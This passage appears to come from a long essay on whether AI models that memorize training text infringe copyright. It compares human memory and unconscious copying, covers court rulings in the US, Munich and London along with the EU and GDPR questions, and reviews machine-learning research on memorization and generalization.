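Sachs's listeners must have realized after a passage or two that a test was coming, and they only had to recognize sentences, which is easier than producing them from memory, so ordinary readers probably remember even less. But the listeners heard each passage only once, so the experiment is poor evidence about words that people encounter repeatedly, such as hymns.

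The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd explain such results with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people form two separate records of an experience at the same time. The verbatim trace holds surface details, such as the exact words, the typeface and the context. The gist trace holds the meaning and lasts longer. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* gives the example of someone who reads the words "pine", "oak" and "willow". While the verbatim trace lasts, this person can say with confidence that "maple" was not on the list. Later, remembering only that the list named trees, the person may think "maple" was on it.

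Copying a plot scene by scene can infringe copyright, and a reader can do that from gist memory, without remembering the exact words. Gist memory can therefore include protected expression as well as the ideas that copyright leaves free.

Brauneis writes that readers mostly retain techniques, styles, moods and broad outlines, and he thinks generative models preserve something fairly similar. The extraction results suggest that this is roughly true for most books but not for a few famous ones.

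### People who learn books by heart

In 1993, at the age of 58, John Basinger began memorizing John Milton's *Paradise Lost* as mental exercise while he worked out on a treadmill. He studied for about an hour a day, often seven lines at a time. In December 2001 he recited the whole poem, more than 60,000 words, over three days. He estimated that memorizing it took 3,000 to 4,000 hours, or three to four minutes per word.

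Seamon, Punjabi and Busch (2010), in *Memorising Milton's Paradise Lost*, tested Basinger when he was 74. Much as in the extraction test for models, they read him two lines from the opening or middle of each of the poem's 12 books and asked for the next ten lines, which averaged 87 words. Basinger had not prepared, and he sometimes needed a few more words to get started. He recalled 88 percent of the words correctly, but he got every word right in only three of the 24 passages. In one passage from Book XI, which he thought he had practised less than the earlier books, he recalled only 24 percent.

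Basinger's everyday memory is ordinary. He forgets names and misplaces his keys. Seamon and colleagues conclude that practice makes exceptional memorizers, though they tested only him. They also mention a man who could recite Edward Gibbon's *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, and scholars in Poland who knew the entire Talmud, but the evidence for these feats is mostly anecdotal.

People can memorize very long texts, but they rarely do it by accident. Basinger set out to learn one poem, whereas Llama 3.1 70B memorized a Harry Potter novel as a by-product of learning to predict text. Repetition seems to matter a great deal in both cases. Basinger also said that the endless repetition gave him new insights into the poem, so a model that has memorized a novel may also have learned other things from it.

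Basinger is a better counterpart than the ordinary reader for the models Judge Alsup considered in *Bartz*. The Copyright Alliance's *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd* quotes and attacks a passage in which Alsup wrote that readers have long memorized the "sweeping themes", "substantive points" and "stylistic solutions" of books. People keep these in gist memory, and copyright mostly doesn't protect them. But very few readers could recite a book almost word for word, as Alsup assumed Anthropic's models could.

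His comparison holds despite this difference, because even Basinger could have memorized a novel still in copyright without asking anyone. He would have needed permission only to recite it to a paying audience.

### Mistaking a memory for a new idea

People sometimes mistake a memory for a new idea of their own. Psychologists call this cryptomnesia, and Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini (1999) describe it in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* as a kind of mental illusion.

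Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the first well-known experiments on cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, in 1989. They had people take turns in a group naming members of a category, such as musical instruments. Each person then tried to recall their own answers, and next to think of ones nobody had given. According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), people claimed someone else's idea as their own in 3 to 9 percent of cases. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) reports substantially more plagiarism in a word-search puzzle that people solved in turns with a computer partner. The rate also depended on how long people waited before the test and how thoroughly they had taken in the words.

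According to the review *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), the leading explanation is a failure of source monitoring, the process by which people work out where a memory came from. This fits fuzzy-trace theory, since the context of an idea belongs to the verbatim trace and would fade before the idea itself. In later experiments, people also made the opposite mistake. When they tried to recall a partner's answers, they often included some of their own, and they did this more often than they claimed the partner's ideas as theirs.

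These experiments are good evidence that people lose track of sources, but much weaker evidence about how often writers copy protected expression. Most of the answers were single words, which copyright does not protect.

Jaeger (2008), in *Does That Sound Familiar?*, connects unconscious copying with implicit memory, which influences what people do without their being aware of it. In a typical test, people read a list that includes the word "monster". Later they see a word with missing letters that could be "monster" or "lobster", and fill in whatever comes to mind. They choose words from the list more often than chance would predict, even when they don't recognize having read them. In another experiment, listening to tunes composed according to hidden rules changed which new tunes people preferred. The research Jaeger reviews doesn't show how long such effects last, which matters because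 the songwriters in the leading cases had supposedly heard the earlier songs years before.

### Songwriters who did not know they were copying

George Harrison, formerly of the Beatles, released "My Sweet Lord" around 1970, and the owner of "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons, sued him. In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1976), Judge Richard Owen of the federal trial court in Manhattan found the songs virtually identical. Both repeat one short musical phrase four times and then another three or four times, with the same grace note in the same place. Harrison's own expert had never come across that sequence in any other song.

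Owen questioned Harrison at length and believed he had not copied deliberately. He concluded that Harrison had settled on the tune because his subconscious knew it had worked before, in a song "his conscious mind did not remember". Owen held that this was still infringement, "no less so even though subconsciously accomplished". An appeals court upheld the decision in 1983.

The case against the singer Michael Bolton was much weaker. The Isley Brothers recorded "Love Is a Wonderful Thing" in 1964, and United Artists released it as a single in 1966, when Bolton was 13. It never reached the Billboard top 100. Bolton and Andrew Goldmark wrote a song with the same title in 1990 and never admitted having heard the earlier one. Three experts in rhythm and blues testified that they hadn't heard of the Isley Brothers' song, and the Copyright Office had registered 129 songs under that title.

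On the other side, disc jockeys testified that they had played the Isley Brothers' song on radio and television in the 1960s. Ronald Isley said that Bolton once told him, "I have all his stuff." On a tape of the songwriting session, Bolton asked Goldmark whether they were writing a Marvin Gaye song. A jury found infringement and awarded $5.4 million.

In *Three Boys Music Corporation v. Michael Bolton* (2000), the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict, though it admitted it might not have reached the same conclusion about whether Bolton had heard the song. It quoted a 1924 opinion in which Judge Learned Hand wrote that a composer is not excused because his "memory has played him a trick". The decision is doubtful evidence that Bolton was remembering the Isley Brothers' song, but it confirms that an honest belief in one's originality is no defence.

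Independent creation does work as a defence. A songwriter who has never encountered an earlier song does not infringe its copyright, even if the two tunes are the same. Brauneis observes that all the significant cases on unconscious copying concern music. He thinks this is because people often remember a melody note for note but seldom a book word for word, and because the average musical work is simpler.

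Jaeger thinks the rule is unfair because unconscious copiers can't be more careful when they don't know they are copying, and they work as hard on their songs as independent creators do. He would let them escape liability if they could overcome a presumption that they had copied knowingly. The proposal is reasonable for songwriters, although Harrison might have found it hard to prove that he hadn't copied knowingly.

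It would do little to help an AI company. Harrison had no way to search his memory for the Chiffons' song, but developers know in advance that their models may memorize text, and they have ways to limit this and to filter the output.

### Why remembering is not copying

Courts held Harrison and Bolton liable for the songs they released, not for remembering the older ones. But the statute doesn't make it obvious why a memory isn't a copy. Loren (2016) explains in *Fixation as Notice in Copyright Law* that a person infringes the reproduction right only by making an unauthorized fixation. Yet a brain is a material object, and Basinger's has held *Paradise Lost* for years, stably enough for him to communicate most of it to an audience. *Panel 5* (2026), notes on a scholars' discussion of software copyright, calls the statute's answer to what counts as a copy "pretty incoherent".

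The rest of the statute makes more sense if memories don't count as copies. The freedom to sing a protected song at home would mean very little if learning the song by heart infringed the reproduction right. The Act also lets courts impound infringing copies and order their destruction, and no judge could sensibly do either to a memory. A person can't sell or lend a memory either. Other people get the work only when the person performs it or writes it down, and copyright already regulates public performances and written copies.

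There is also a moral reason. A right to control what people remember would be a right to control part of their thinking, and few people would accept that to protect book sales.

These reasons are persuasive for people, but most of them depend on the memory being inside a person. A company can sell, duplicate or delete a file of parameters. Anyone who wants to exempt the file because it resembles a memory needs a reason that still applies outside a person's mind.

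### Secrets that employees remember

Trade secret law restricts the use of human memory more directly. Employees who change jobs may take their general skill and experience with them, including what they learned at the old employer's expense, but not the employer's secrets. In most American states, this applies even to secrets they have only memorized.

The leading example is the Ohio Supreme Court's decision in *Al Minor & Assoc., Inc. v. Martin* (2008). Robert Martin worked for a firm that ran retirement plans for about 500 clients and kept its client list confidential. He had not signed a noncompete agreement. He set up his own company, resigned in 2003 without taking any documents, and won over 15 of the firm's clients using information he remembered. He argued that his former employer should have no right to control the use of his memory. The court disagreed, because Ohio's statute protects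 "information" and does not distinguish between what is written down and what is memorized. Martin had to pay $25,973, the fees the firm had lost.

Under the court's ruling, employees may still use what they casually remember from a job if it isn't a trade secret, according to *Ohio Supreme Court Agrees That Former Employee's Use of Secret Client Information* (2008), a post on an employment law blog. This distinction is hard to apply, as York University's *Ohio Supreme Court Holds that Retained Memory Can Constitute a Trade Secret* points out, because people can't erase what they learned in a previous job. But if the law exempted memorized trade secrets, employers would have good reason to tell their staff less.

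This rule goes further than copyright. Martin was liable for using the list he remembered, even though he never published it. Copyright lets a novelist use anything in a rival's book except its expression. The difference makes sense because Martin learned the names in confidence, while a published novel is not secret. *Al Minor* therefore doesn't help authors who object to training on their published books. It would matter more to a company whose confidential files ended up in a training set, since the developer could hardly defend itself by saying that its model had merely learned them.

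### The same rule for chatbots

A developer who claims a human reader's freedom to learn should also accept a human reader's liability for what the model produces. If a chatbot gives a user several pages of a protected novel, the company can't excuse the copying by saying that the model learned them, or that nobody at the company intended or noticed it. George Harrison was held liable for copying "He's So Fine" even though he did it unconsciously. The company could still argue fair use, as a reviewer who quotes a novel can, but it would have to defend that particular output.

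The rule might be harder on developers than on songwriters. The Isley Brothers had to persuade a jury that a teenager in Connecticut had probably heard their song, but authors who can inspect a training dataset can look for their own book. If it is there, the developer will struggle to claim independent creation.

Harrison chose to release his song, but developers can reply that a chatbot responds to a user's prompt. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) stresses the user's role in producing copied text, and this is somewhat persuasive when someone pastes in a page of a novel and asks for the next one. But a painter who copies a protected picture at a customer's request is still liable. The law is more lenient towards the owner of a photocopier that customers operate themselves. A developer who wants that leniency has to argue that its model is like a photocopier, which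 is hard to reconcile with the argument that the model is like a reader.

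## Whether a trained model is itself a copy

Llama 3.1 70B can output nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, so its parameters must hold the text in some form. If that makes the parameters a copy in the legal sense, Meta reproduced the novel by making the model, and everyone who downloads the model reproduces the novel again. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), this would be true even if nobody prompted the model for the text. Lemley and Cooper expect that companies that release their parameters could owe more than companies that keep theirs private, because more copies of their models exist. Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and *The New York Times* has requested the destruction of OpenAI's models.

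No American court has decided whether a model can be a copy. Some plaintiffs have argued instead that a model is a derivative work, like a translation, of everything in its training data. Judges have mostly rejected this, because a derivative work must be substantially similar to the original. Judge Chhabria called the argument "nonsensical" early in *Kadrey*. Memorization supports the narrower claim that a model is a copy of the specific works it can reproduce. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions within a week of each other on whether a model was a copy.

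### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The songs included Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. GEMA said simple questions were enough to make ChatGPT reproduce large parts of the lyrics word for word. OpenAI admitted that its models could repeat training text unintentionally. But it said the models learn only patterns and statistical correlations, and that the output depends on what the user types, according to SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025).

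On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour. It found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, and that the lyrics were too long and complex for the models to have produced them by coincidence. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a passage stating that, in general, the token probabilities for memorized text are "often close to 100%". If each token has a probability of 0.99, a model will reproduce a 50-token passage word for word about 60 percent of the time.

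The EU's 2001 copyright directive covers reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court therefore considered it irrelevant that the models stored the lyrics as probability values rather than as plain text.

OpenAI also relied on the German version of the EU's exception for text and data mining. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), the court accepted that the exception covers copies made while assembling a dataset, but found that it does not cover the training itself. Mining produces information about works, but this training had put the lyrics themselves into the model. The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that users alone were responsible for the outputs, according to the law firm CMS.

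The finding that the models contained the lyrics is well supported, since no user could have supplied them by asking a simple question. The ruling on the mining exception seems broader than necessary. The court could have held that memorized lyrics fall outside the exception without ruling on training that leaves no recoverable text.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, to pay damages, and to disclose what it had trained on and what it had earned. It dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The judgment is not final. Lemley and Cooper describe it as under appeal, and no appeal decision seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

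The Munich court has since ruled against Suno, a music-generation company, in a case about six compositions. It again found that memorization in the model was reproduction, and compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). It also applied American law to Suno's training in the United States and found that it was not fair use. Suno had got the songs from YouTube by circumventing the site's download restrictions.

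### Photographs in London

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in England in 2023 for training the image generator Stable Diffusion on millions of its pictures. By trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. It dropped its claims about training and about the model's outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*.

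The remaining claim was about importing. Under British law, a company infringes copyright if it imports an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's parameters met this test, as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The argument depended on how Stability had made the model, not on whether the model still contained any photographs.

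On November 4, 2025, Judge Joanna Smith of the High Court agreed that an article can be intangible, so a downloaded model could be one. But she held, as reported in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*, that a model can't be an infringing copy if it "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" and never did. According to her judgment, the model's parameters "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images, and any single image has only a limited effect on them.

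Smith's reading of the statute avoids a strange result. Suppose a novelist illegally photocopies a rival's book while doing research. If an infringing copy didn't have to contain anything from the original, the finished novel might count as one even if it borrowed nothing.

The technical findings are less convincing as a general account of image models. A JPEG doesn't directly store pixel values either, yet it counts as a copy. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said in 2022 that the company had compressed two billion images, totaling 100,000 gigabytes, into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, far too little to store them all, but a model can store a few images in detail and almost nothing of the rest. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted about a hundred near-copies of training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion.

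Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on what she called a question of law "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" (The National Archives, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of November 9, 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*), and no decision seems to have appeared by early December. Getty argues that an infringing copy need not involve an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025, Press Gazette), so even if it wins, the ruling won't establish that models contain the works they were trained on.

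### How far the rulings conflict

Much of the difference between the two results comes from the evidence each court saw. GEMA showed the Munich court lyrics that the model had produced, while Getty based its remaining claim on the training process. An English judge who saw Llama 3.1 70B reproduce a Harry Potter novel could find that it stores the novel without contradicting Smith, whose conclusion was about a model that stores nothing. A German judge could likewise decide that a model contains no copy of a photograph if nobody can get the photograph out of it.

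The statutes also differ. GEMA relied on a broad right against reproduction in any form, while Getty had to show that an imported object met the British definition of an infringing copy. But the courts also seem to disagree about how to describe parameters. The Munich court treated probability values as one more format for storing a work, while Smith treated the lack of stored pixels as evidence that there was no copy. An appeals court in either country may have to decide whether parameters can count as a format for storing a work.

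### The case before the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the question for Germany, though not for the United Kingdom. Its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company, which runs news websites in Hungary, claims that Google trained its Gemini models on its articles and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them for users in 2023 and 2024. The chatbot can look up web pages while answering a question, so it can reproduce an article its model was never trained on. A Budapest court referred four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

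On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, recommended that it decline to answer the training questions. There was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and he did not consider training an "online use", which is what the EU's special right for press publishers covers. He advised that retrieving articles and reusing them in answers can infringe that right in some circumstances, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

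In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) discussed training anyway, but warned that some of his views on it were provisional. He concluded that training involves reproducing works, but that the copying neither conflicts with their normal exploitation nor unreasonably harms their owners, which favours applying the mining exception. If the Court agreed, the Munich court's ruling that the exception doesn't extend to training would be hard to defend. GEMA might still win on narrower grounds, because the exception lets a company keep copies only as long as mining requires, and a model that can reproduce a song's lyrics keeps them indefinitely.

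EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026) noted that the opinion is not binding and that the judges had not yet ruled. If the judges follow Szpunar's main recommendation, they will leave the status of trained models for a later case.

### Files, compression and statistics

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model may contain a particular novel even though nobody can yet point to the parameters that hold it. They count a work as memorized if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. In their view, a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it in the sense used by copyright law, whether or not the copy infringes.

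The economist Tyler Cowen mocked this kind of argument after *The New York Times* sued OpenAI. If you measure a toothpick precisely enough in the right unit and convert the number into text, he wrote, you can find the newspaper's lead article in it, so the *Times* should sue the toothpick company. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a model, unlike a toothpick, is not neutral, because training makes it much better at producing some texts than others.

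A toothpick and a model differ in how much of the article the user has to supply. Anyone who chooses a unit of measurement in which a toothpick's length encodes today's front page must already have the front page. Lemley and Cooper make the same point about Microsoft Word, which contains every letter of *Hamlet* but produces the play only if someone types it.

This difference can be measured in bits. If a model assigns a passage probability p, someone who wants exactly that passage has to supply about −log₂ p bits beyond the prompt. A strongly memorized 50-token passage with a probability of 95 percent takes less than a tenth of a bit, and a passage with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits. With a model trained on English but not on the passage, it might take 87 bits. Choosing the same 200 or so characters one by one from the letters and the space would take about 950.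 Unlike a toothpick, then, a model that has memorized a passage needs little information beyond the prompt to produce it.

Viewing training as data compression leads to a similar conclusion. Since predictable text compresses well, training in effect produces a compact representation of the data. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the web. Cooper and Grimmelmann add that the blur is uneven, since a model may retain one novel almost perfectly and another only faintly.

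But compression doesn't prove that a model contains any particular work. A model that predicts English well can also compress tomorrow's newspaper, which it can't contain because the newspaper hasn't been written yet. Lemley and Cooper accept this, and say that compression matters to copyright when it preserves a specific work closely enough for someone to recover it. The compression argument therefore depends on evidence of memorization.

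Developers reply that parameters hold only statistics, which produce text when somebody enters a prompt. Haviv and colleagues, in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a scan of someone's brain. The scan contains information about the picture, but a separate program has to turn it into a recognizable image. Lemley and Cooper object that extraction involves no separate program, because the model that supposedly holds the text also generates it. Properly designed experiments also rule out the prompt as the source of the words.

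The fact that a model needs a prompt to reproduce a text is, on its own, a weak argument that the model isn't a copy. A DVD needs a player, but it is still a copy of the film. Describing the parameters as statistics doesn't help much either, since statistics can be detailed enough to determine every word of a chapter. The case against calling the model a copy is stronger when it reproduces the text only rarely.

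### How easily the text comes out

Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will treat a model as a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract from it. They find no clear answer in the statute because its definitions conflict. A copy must be an object in which a work is fixed, but the definition of "fixed" covers only embodiments made "by or under the authority of the author". Under a literal reading, an unauthorized copy would not be a copy. Courts have ignored this problem, so Lemley and Cooper look to earlier technologies for guidance.

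Lemley and Cooper compare a trained model to *No Man's Sky*, a video game whose software generates planets partly at random as the player reaches them. They think a court would say that the planets don't exist in the game beforehand, though no court has ruled on this. They apply the same reasoning to a model that produces a passage once in a thousand tries. The model doesn't contain the other 999 outputs in advance, so it seems odd to say that it contains the one that infringes.

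Their answer therefore depends on the book. They think a court would probably find a copy of the first Harry Potter novel in Llama 3.1 70B, because a short prompt reliably produces the whole book. They think the model contains no legally meaningful copy of *Sandman Slim*, because they could extract almost none of it. They conclude that a model holds ingredients rather than a copy when a work comes out only after thousands of varied attempts. Cooper takes a narrower view here than in his essay with Grimmelmann, because he now accepts that a model can memorize a work without being a copy of it.

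The test is workable, but it makes whether a file counts as a copy depend partly on software outside the file. A passage with a probability of one in a thousand may still be far more likely than any alternative. A program that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities will rarely produce it, while one that uses the same parameters but searches for the most likely sequence may produce it every time. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge this difficulty, call their conclusion tentative, and find the likely result unsatisfying as policy.

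Even if a model is a copy, its developer may not be liable in the United States. Courts excuse trivial copying, such as a poster briefly visible in the background of a film, and Lemley and Cooper suggest extending this exception to text that users can't practically extract. The copy might also be fair use. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup assumed that the models could reproduce the plaintiffs' books and still found that training them was fair use. Germany has no general fair use defence, so whether a model is a copy probably matters more there.

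### Judging the developer's training choices

In *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that courts look at how a developer trained its model. Under their approach, which borrows Lemley and Casey's phrase "fair learning", a court would ask whether any training decision substantially increased memorization. They compare this to product liability, where a court may ask whether a particular design choice caused an injury. American courts have also considered design in fair use cases. For example, Google's use of small, low-resolution thumbnails helped it defend its image search.

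Wei and colleagues demonstrate the approach on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published the training data. That data, called the Pile, combines 22 datasets. Its creators repeated the datasets they considered better, so training went through some of them, such as Wikipedia, up to three times. Wei and colleagues therefore examine two decisions: which datasets to include and which to repeat.

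To measure the effect of repetition, the researchers use documents that the Pile's creators randomly set aside for testing. These should resemble the training documents on average, so if the model predicts the training documents better, training on them is the likely cause. The researchers then check whether this gap is wider for the repeated datasets. They use four measures, including the model's loss and how often it correctly continues a 40-token prompt for 10 tokens. Ten-token matches prove little by themselves, as the extraction experiments showed, but comparing the match rates for training and unseen documents corrects for matches the model would produce by ordinary prediction.

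The effect of the choice of datasets is harder to study, because nobody chose them at random and training a new model without each one would be expensive. Wei and colleagues look at whether the model memorizes a text better when the text overlaps with other datasets. This shows only a correlation, since texts that appear in many places may be easier to predict for other reasons.

They present Pythia as a demonstration, not as evidence about other models, but commercial developers make similar choices. Meta emphasized high-quality data late in Llama 3's training, and the *Hubble* experiment found that passages seen late are easier to extract. *The New York Times* alleges that the companies it is suing gave its articles extra weight. Under this proposal, a developer could answer such claims by showing that it had removed duplicates and tested the effect.

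The proposal is a better guide to fault than to whether a copy exists. A careful developer may still produce a model that recites a novel, just as George Harrison copied a song without meaning to. The measures also count memorized facts, not only protected expression, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Evidence about training choices would be most useful in deciding whether a use is fair or how much a developer should pay. Using it that way would also give developers a reason to reduce memorization, which they wouldn't have if courts treated every model as a copy of everything in its training data.

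### Personal data in a model

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) raises the same question about personal data, which is information about anyone who can be identified. If a model's parameters contain such data, a company needs a legal basis even to store the model, and the people concerned may be entitled to have their data corrected or deleted.

In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models contain no personal data. It reasoned that a model holds fragments of words and mathematical relationships between them, not records about individuals. People could therefore assert their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. On this view, even if a company broke the law by training a model on personal data, another company could lawfully use that model.

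The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different position in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must assess each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data through queries, even unintentionally. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. If a developer trained a model unlawfully and it still contains personal data, this may affect whether others can lawfully use it.

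The Board's approach fits the extraction experiments better than the Hamburg authority's. Splitting a name into tokens doesn't make the person anonymous if the model reproduces the name with an address in response to a simple question. The authority's argument would also imply that no model contains a novel, since novels are split into tokens too.

France's authority adopted a similar approach in July 2025, telling developers to test whether people can extract personal data from their models and to document the results. Under an amendment to California's privacy law, in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

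EU law may move in the other direction. In September 2025, the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes may be personal for one organization but not for another that cannot realistically identify anyone. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this into the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board opposed the change in February 2026. Under such a rule, a model might contain personal data for the developer that holds the training set but not for a company that only runs the model. If an ordinary question brings out someone's name and address, though, the model would probably contain personal data for that company too.

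Copyright and data protection also differ in what they protect. Copyright does not protect facts, so a developer can defend a model by showing that it retained facts from a newspaper but not the wording. That defence fails under data protection law, which may cover the fact itself if it is about a person. A model can reveal a home address in only a few tokens, and in a sentence that no newspaper printed.

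## Whether models learn ideas or only recombine expression

Anyone may use the ideas, facts and techniques in a novel. If training extracts mostly these, Lemley and Casey's defence of it is strong, even though the developer copies whole books to do it. If a model writes by stitching together pieces of other people's prose, its output may contain protected expression that nobody has recognized. Extraction tests can't settle which of these models do, because the tests detect repeated text, and most of what chatbots write contains no long repeated passages. Studies of generalization, or how well models handle new cases, provide better evidence.

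### Perfect scores on random labels

A model's accuracy on its own training data is weak evidence of how well it generalizes. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories and gave every picture a random label, so that a frog might be labeled "truck". This removed any connection between the pictures and their labels. A network with about 1.65 million parameters still learned to give the assigned label for every training picture. On new pictures it scored 9.78 percent, about the same as guessing. When the researchers trained the same network on the true labels, it again got every training picture right, but it also correctly labeled up to 89 percent of new ones.

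A model with a perfect training score may therefore have learned a great deal, or nothing beyond a list of its training examples. Only cases kept out of training can show the difference, so OpenAI was right to judge its models by their predictions on such text. It is still unclear why networks generalize at all. Much as Zhang and colleagues did, the essay *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (August 2026) observes that the same procedure can fit pure noise and yet usually does well on new data.

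In other runs, Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels. The networks fitted all of them, true and false, and their accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of false labels rose. At intermediate levels, a single network had both learned the real pattern and memorized the exceptions. So neither a developer's proof that a model generalizes nor an author's extraction of a chapter from it shows that the model only generalizes or only memorizes.

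### Why a good learner memorizes rare cases

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that for some kinds of data, eliminating memorization would make a model less accurate. Developers may therefore be unable to remove memorization without also weakening generalization.

Suppose a program learns to sort animal photographs from 50,000 labelled examples, and exactly one shows a kiwi, a flightless bird whose feathers look like fur. Nothing in the other photographs suggests that it is a bird, and the program's general rule would classify it as a mammal. The program can either memorize the label "bird" or follow the rule. If about one photograph in 50,000 shows a kiwi, memorizing the label will help with later kiwis. If the photograph is an oddity that will never recur, memorizing its label won't help but will do almost no harm. It is impossible to tell from a single example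 which is true, so the best policy is to memorize the label either way.

Each rare kind of animal matters very little, but together the rare kinds can make up a large part of the data. In Feldman's numerical example, a learner is trained on 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, and the frequency of each kind is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. About 17 percent of the examples are then the only one of their kind. With ten possible labels, even the best learner gets about 15 percent of new cases wrong. A learner that doesn't fit the single examples has an error rate on new cases about 7 percentage points higher.

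Feldman's memorization score for a training example is the probability that a model labels the example correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. If a model labels a photograph of a kiwi correctly 95 percent of the time when the photograph is in its training data and 10 percent of the time when it is not, the score is 0.85.

The theory is a good answer to anyone who thinks that memorization proves a failure to learn. But it does little to excuse a model that recites novels, because it doesn't imply that a good model of English has to contain a Harry Potter book. The theory is about memorizing labels, and a program can remember that a photograph shows a bird without being able to reproduce the photograph. The nearest counterpart in text is probably a fact that appears in only one document, such as the birthplace of an obscure painter, and copyright doesn't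 protect facts. The theory is also about examples that appear once, whereas models mostly recite works that appear many times in their training data.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), warns that memorizing can make a model worse when many labels are wrong, and finds it unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

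### Memorizing first, generalizing later

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small network on division in an arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 96, as a clock starts again after 12. In this arithmetic, 5 divided by 2 is 51, because 2 × 51 is 102, which is 5 more than 97 and so counts as 5. The network saw half of the possible divisions. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the data indicated that 6 comes after 5.

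Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all its training examples right. It showed little ability to solve the other half of the problems, which it had not trained on, until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of those right. The researchers called this delayed generalization "grokking". They also studied networks that had learned addition in the same modular arithmetic, where counting returns to zero after the highest number, and found the numbers arranged roughly in a circle. This arrangement matches the structure of the arithmetic, which no single training example shows.

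This is unusually clear evidence that a network can infer the rule behind a list of examples. But with the formula x³ + xy² + y, the network memorized its training examples and never generalized within the steps allowed, even when trained on 95 percent of the table.

The experiment is weaker evidence about chatbots. At the researchers' usual settings, a million steps means roughly 110,000 passes through the training examples, while large language models usually get only a few passes through most of their data. The long delay also seems to depend on the training setup. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Division also has a short rule for a model to find. Grammar has rules too, but there may be no rule that produces a particular page of Toni Morrison and is shorter than the page.

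### Facts that work in only one direction

Language models can also generalize much less than a person would. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. For facts worded in this order, with the description first, the model gave the correct name 96.7 percent of the time when prompted with a reworded description, but the correct description only 0.1 percent of the time when prompted with the name. For facts learned with the name first, prompting the model with the description made the correct name no more probable than a random one.

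Tests with real facts gave a similar result. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the child only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. People also find some things harder in reverse, such as reciting the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark.

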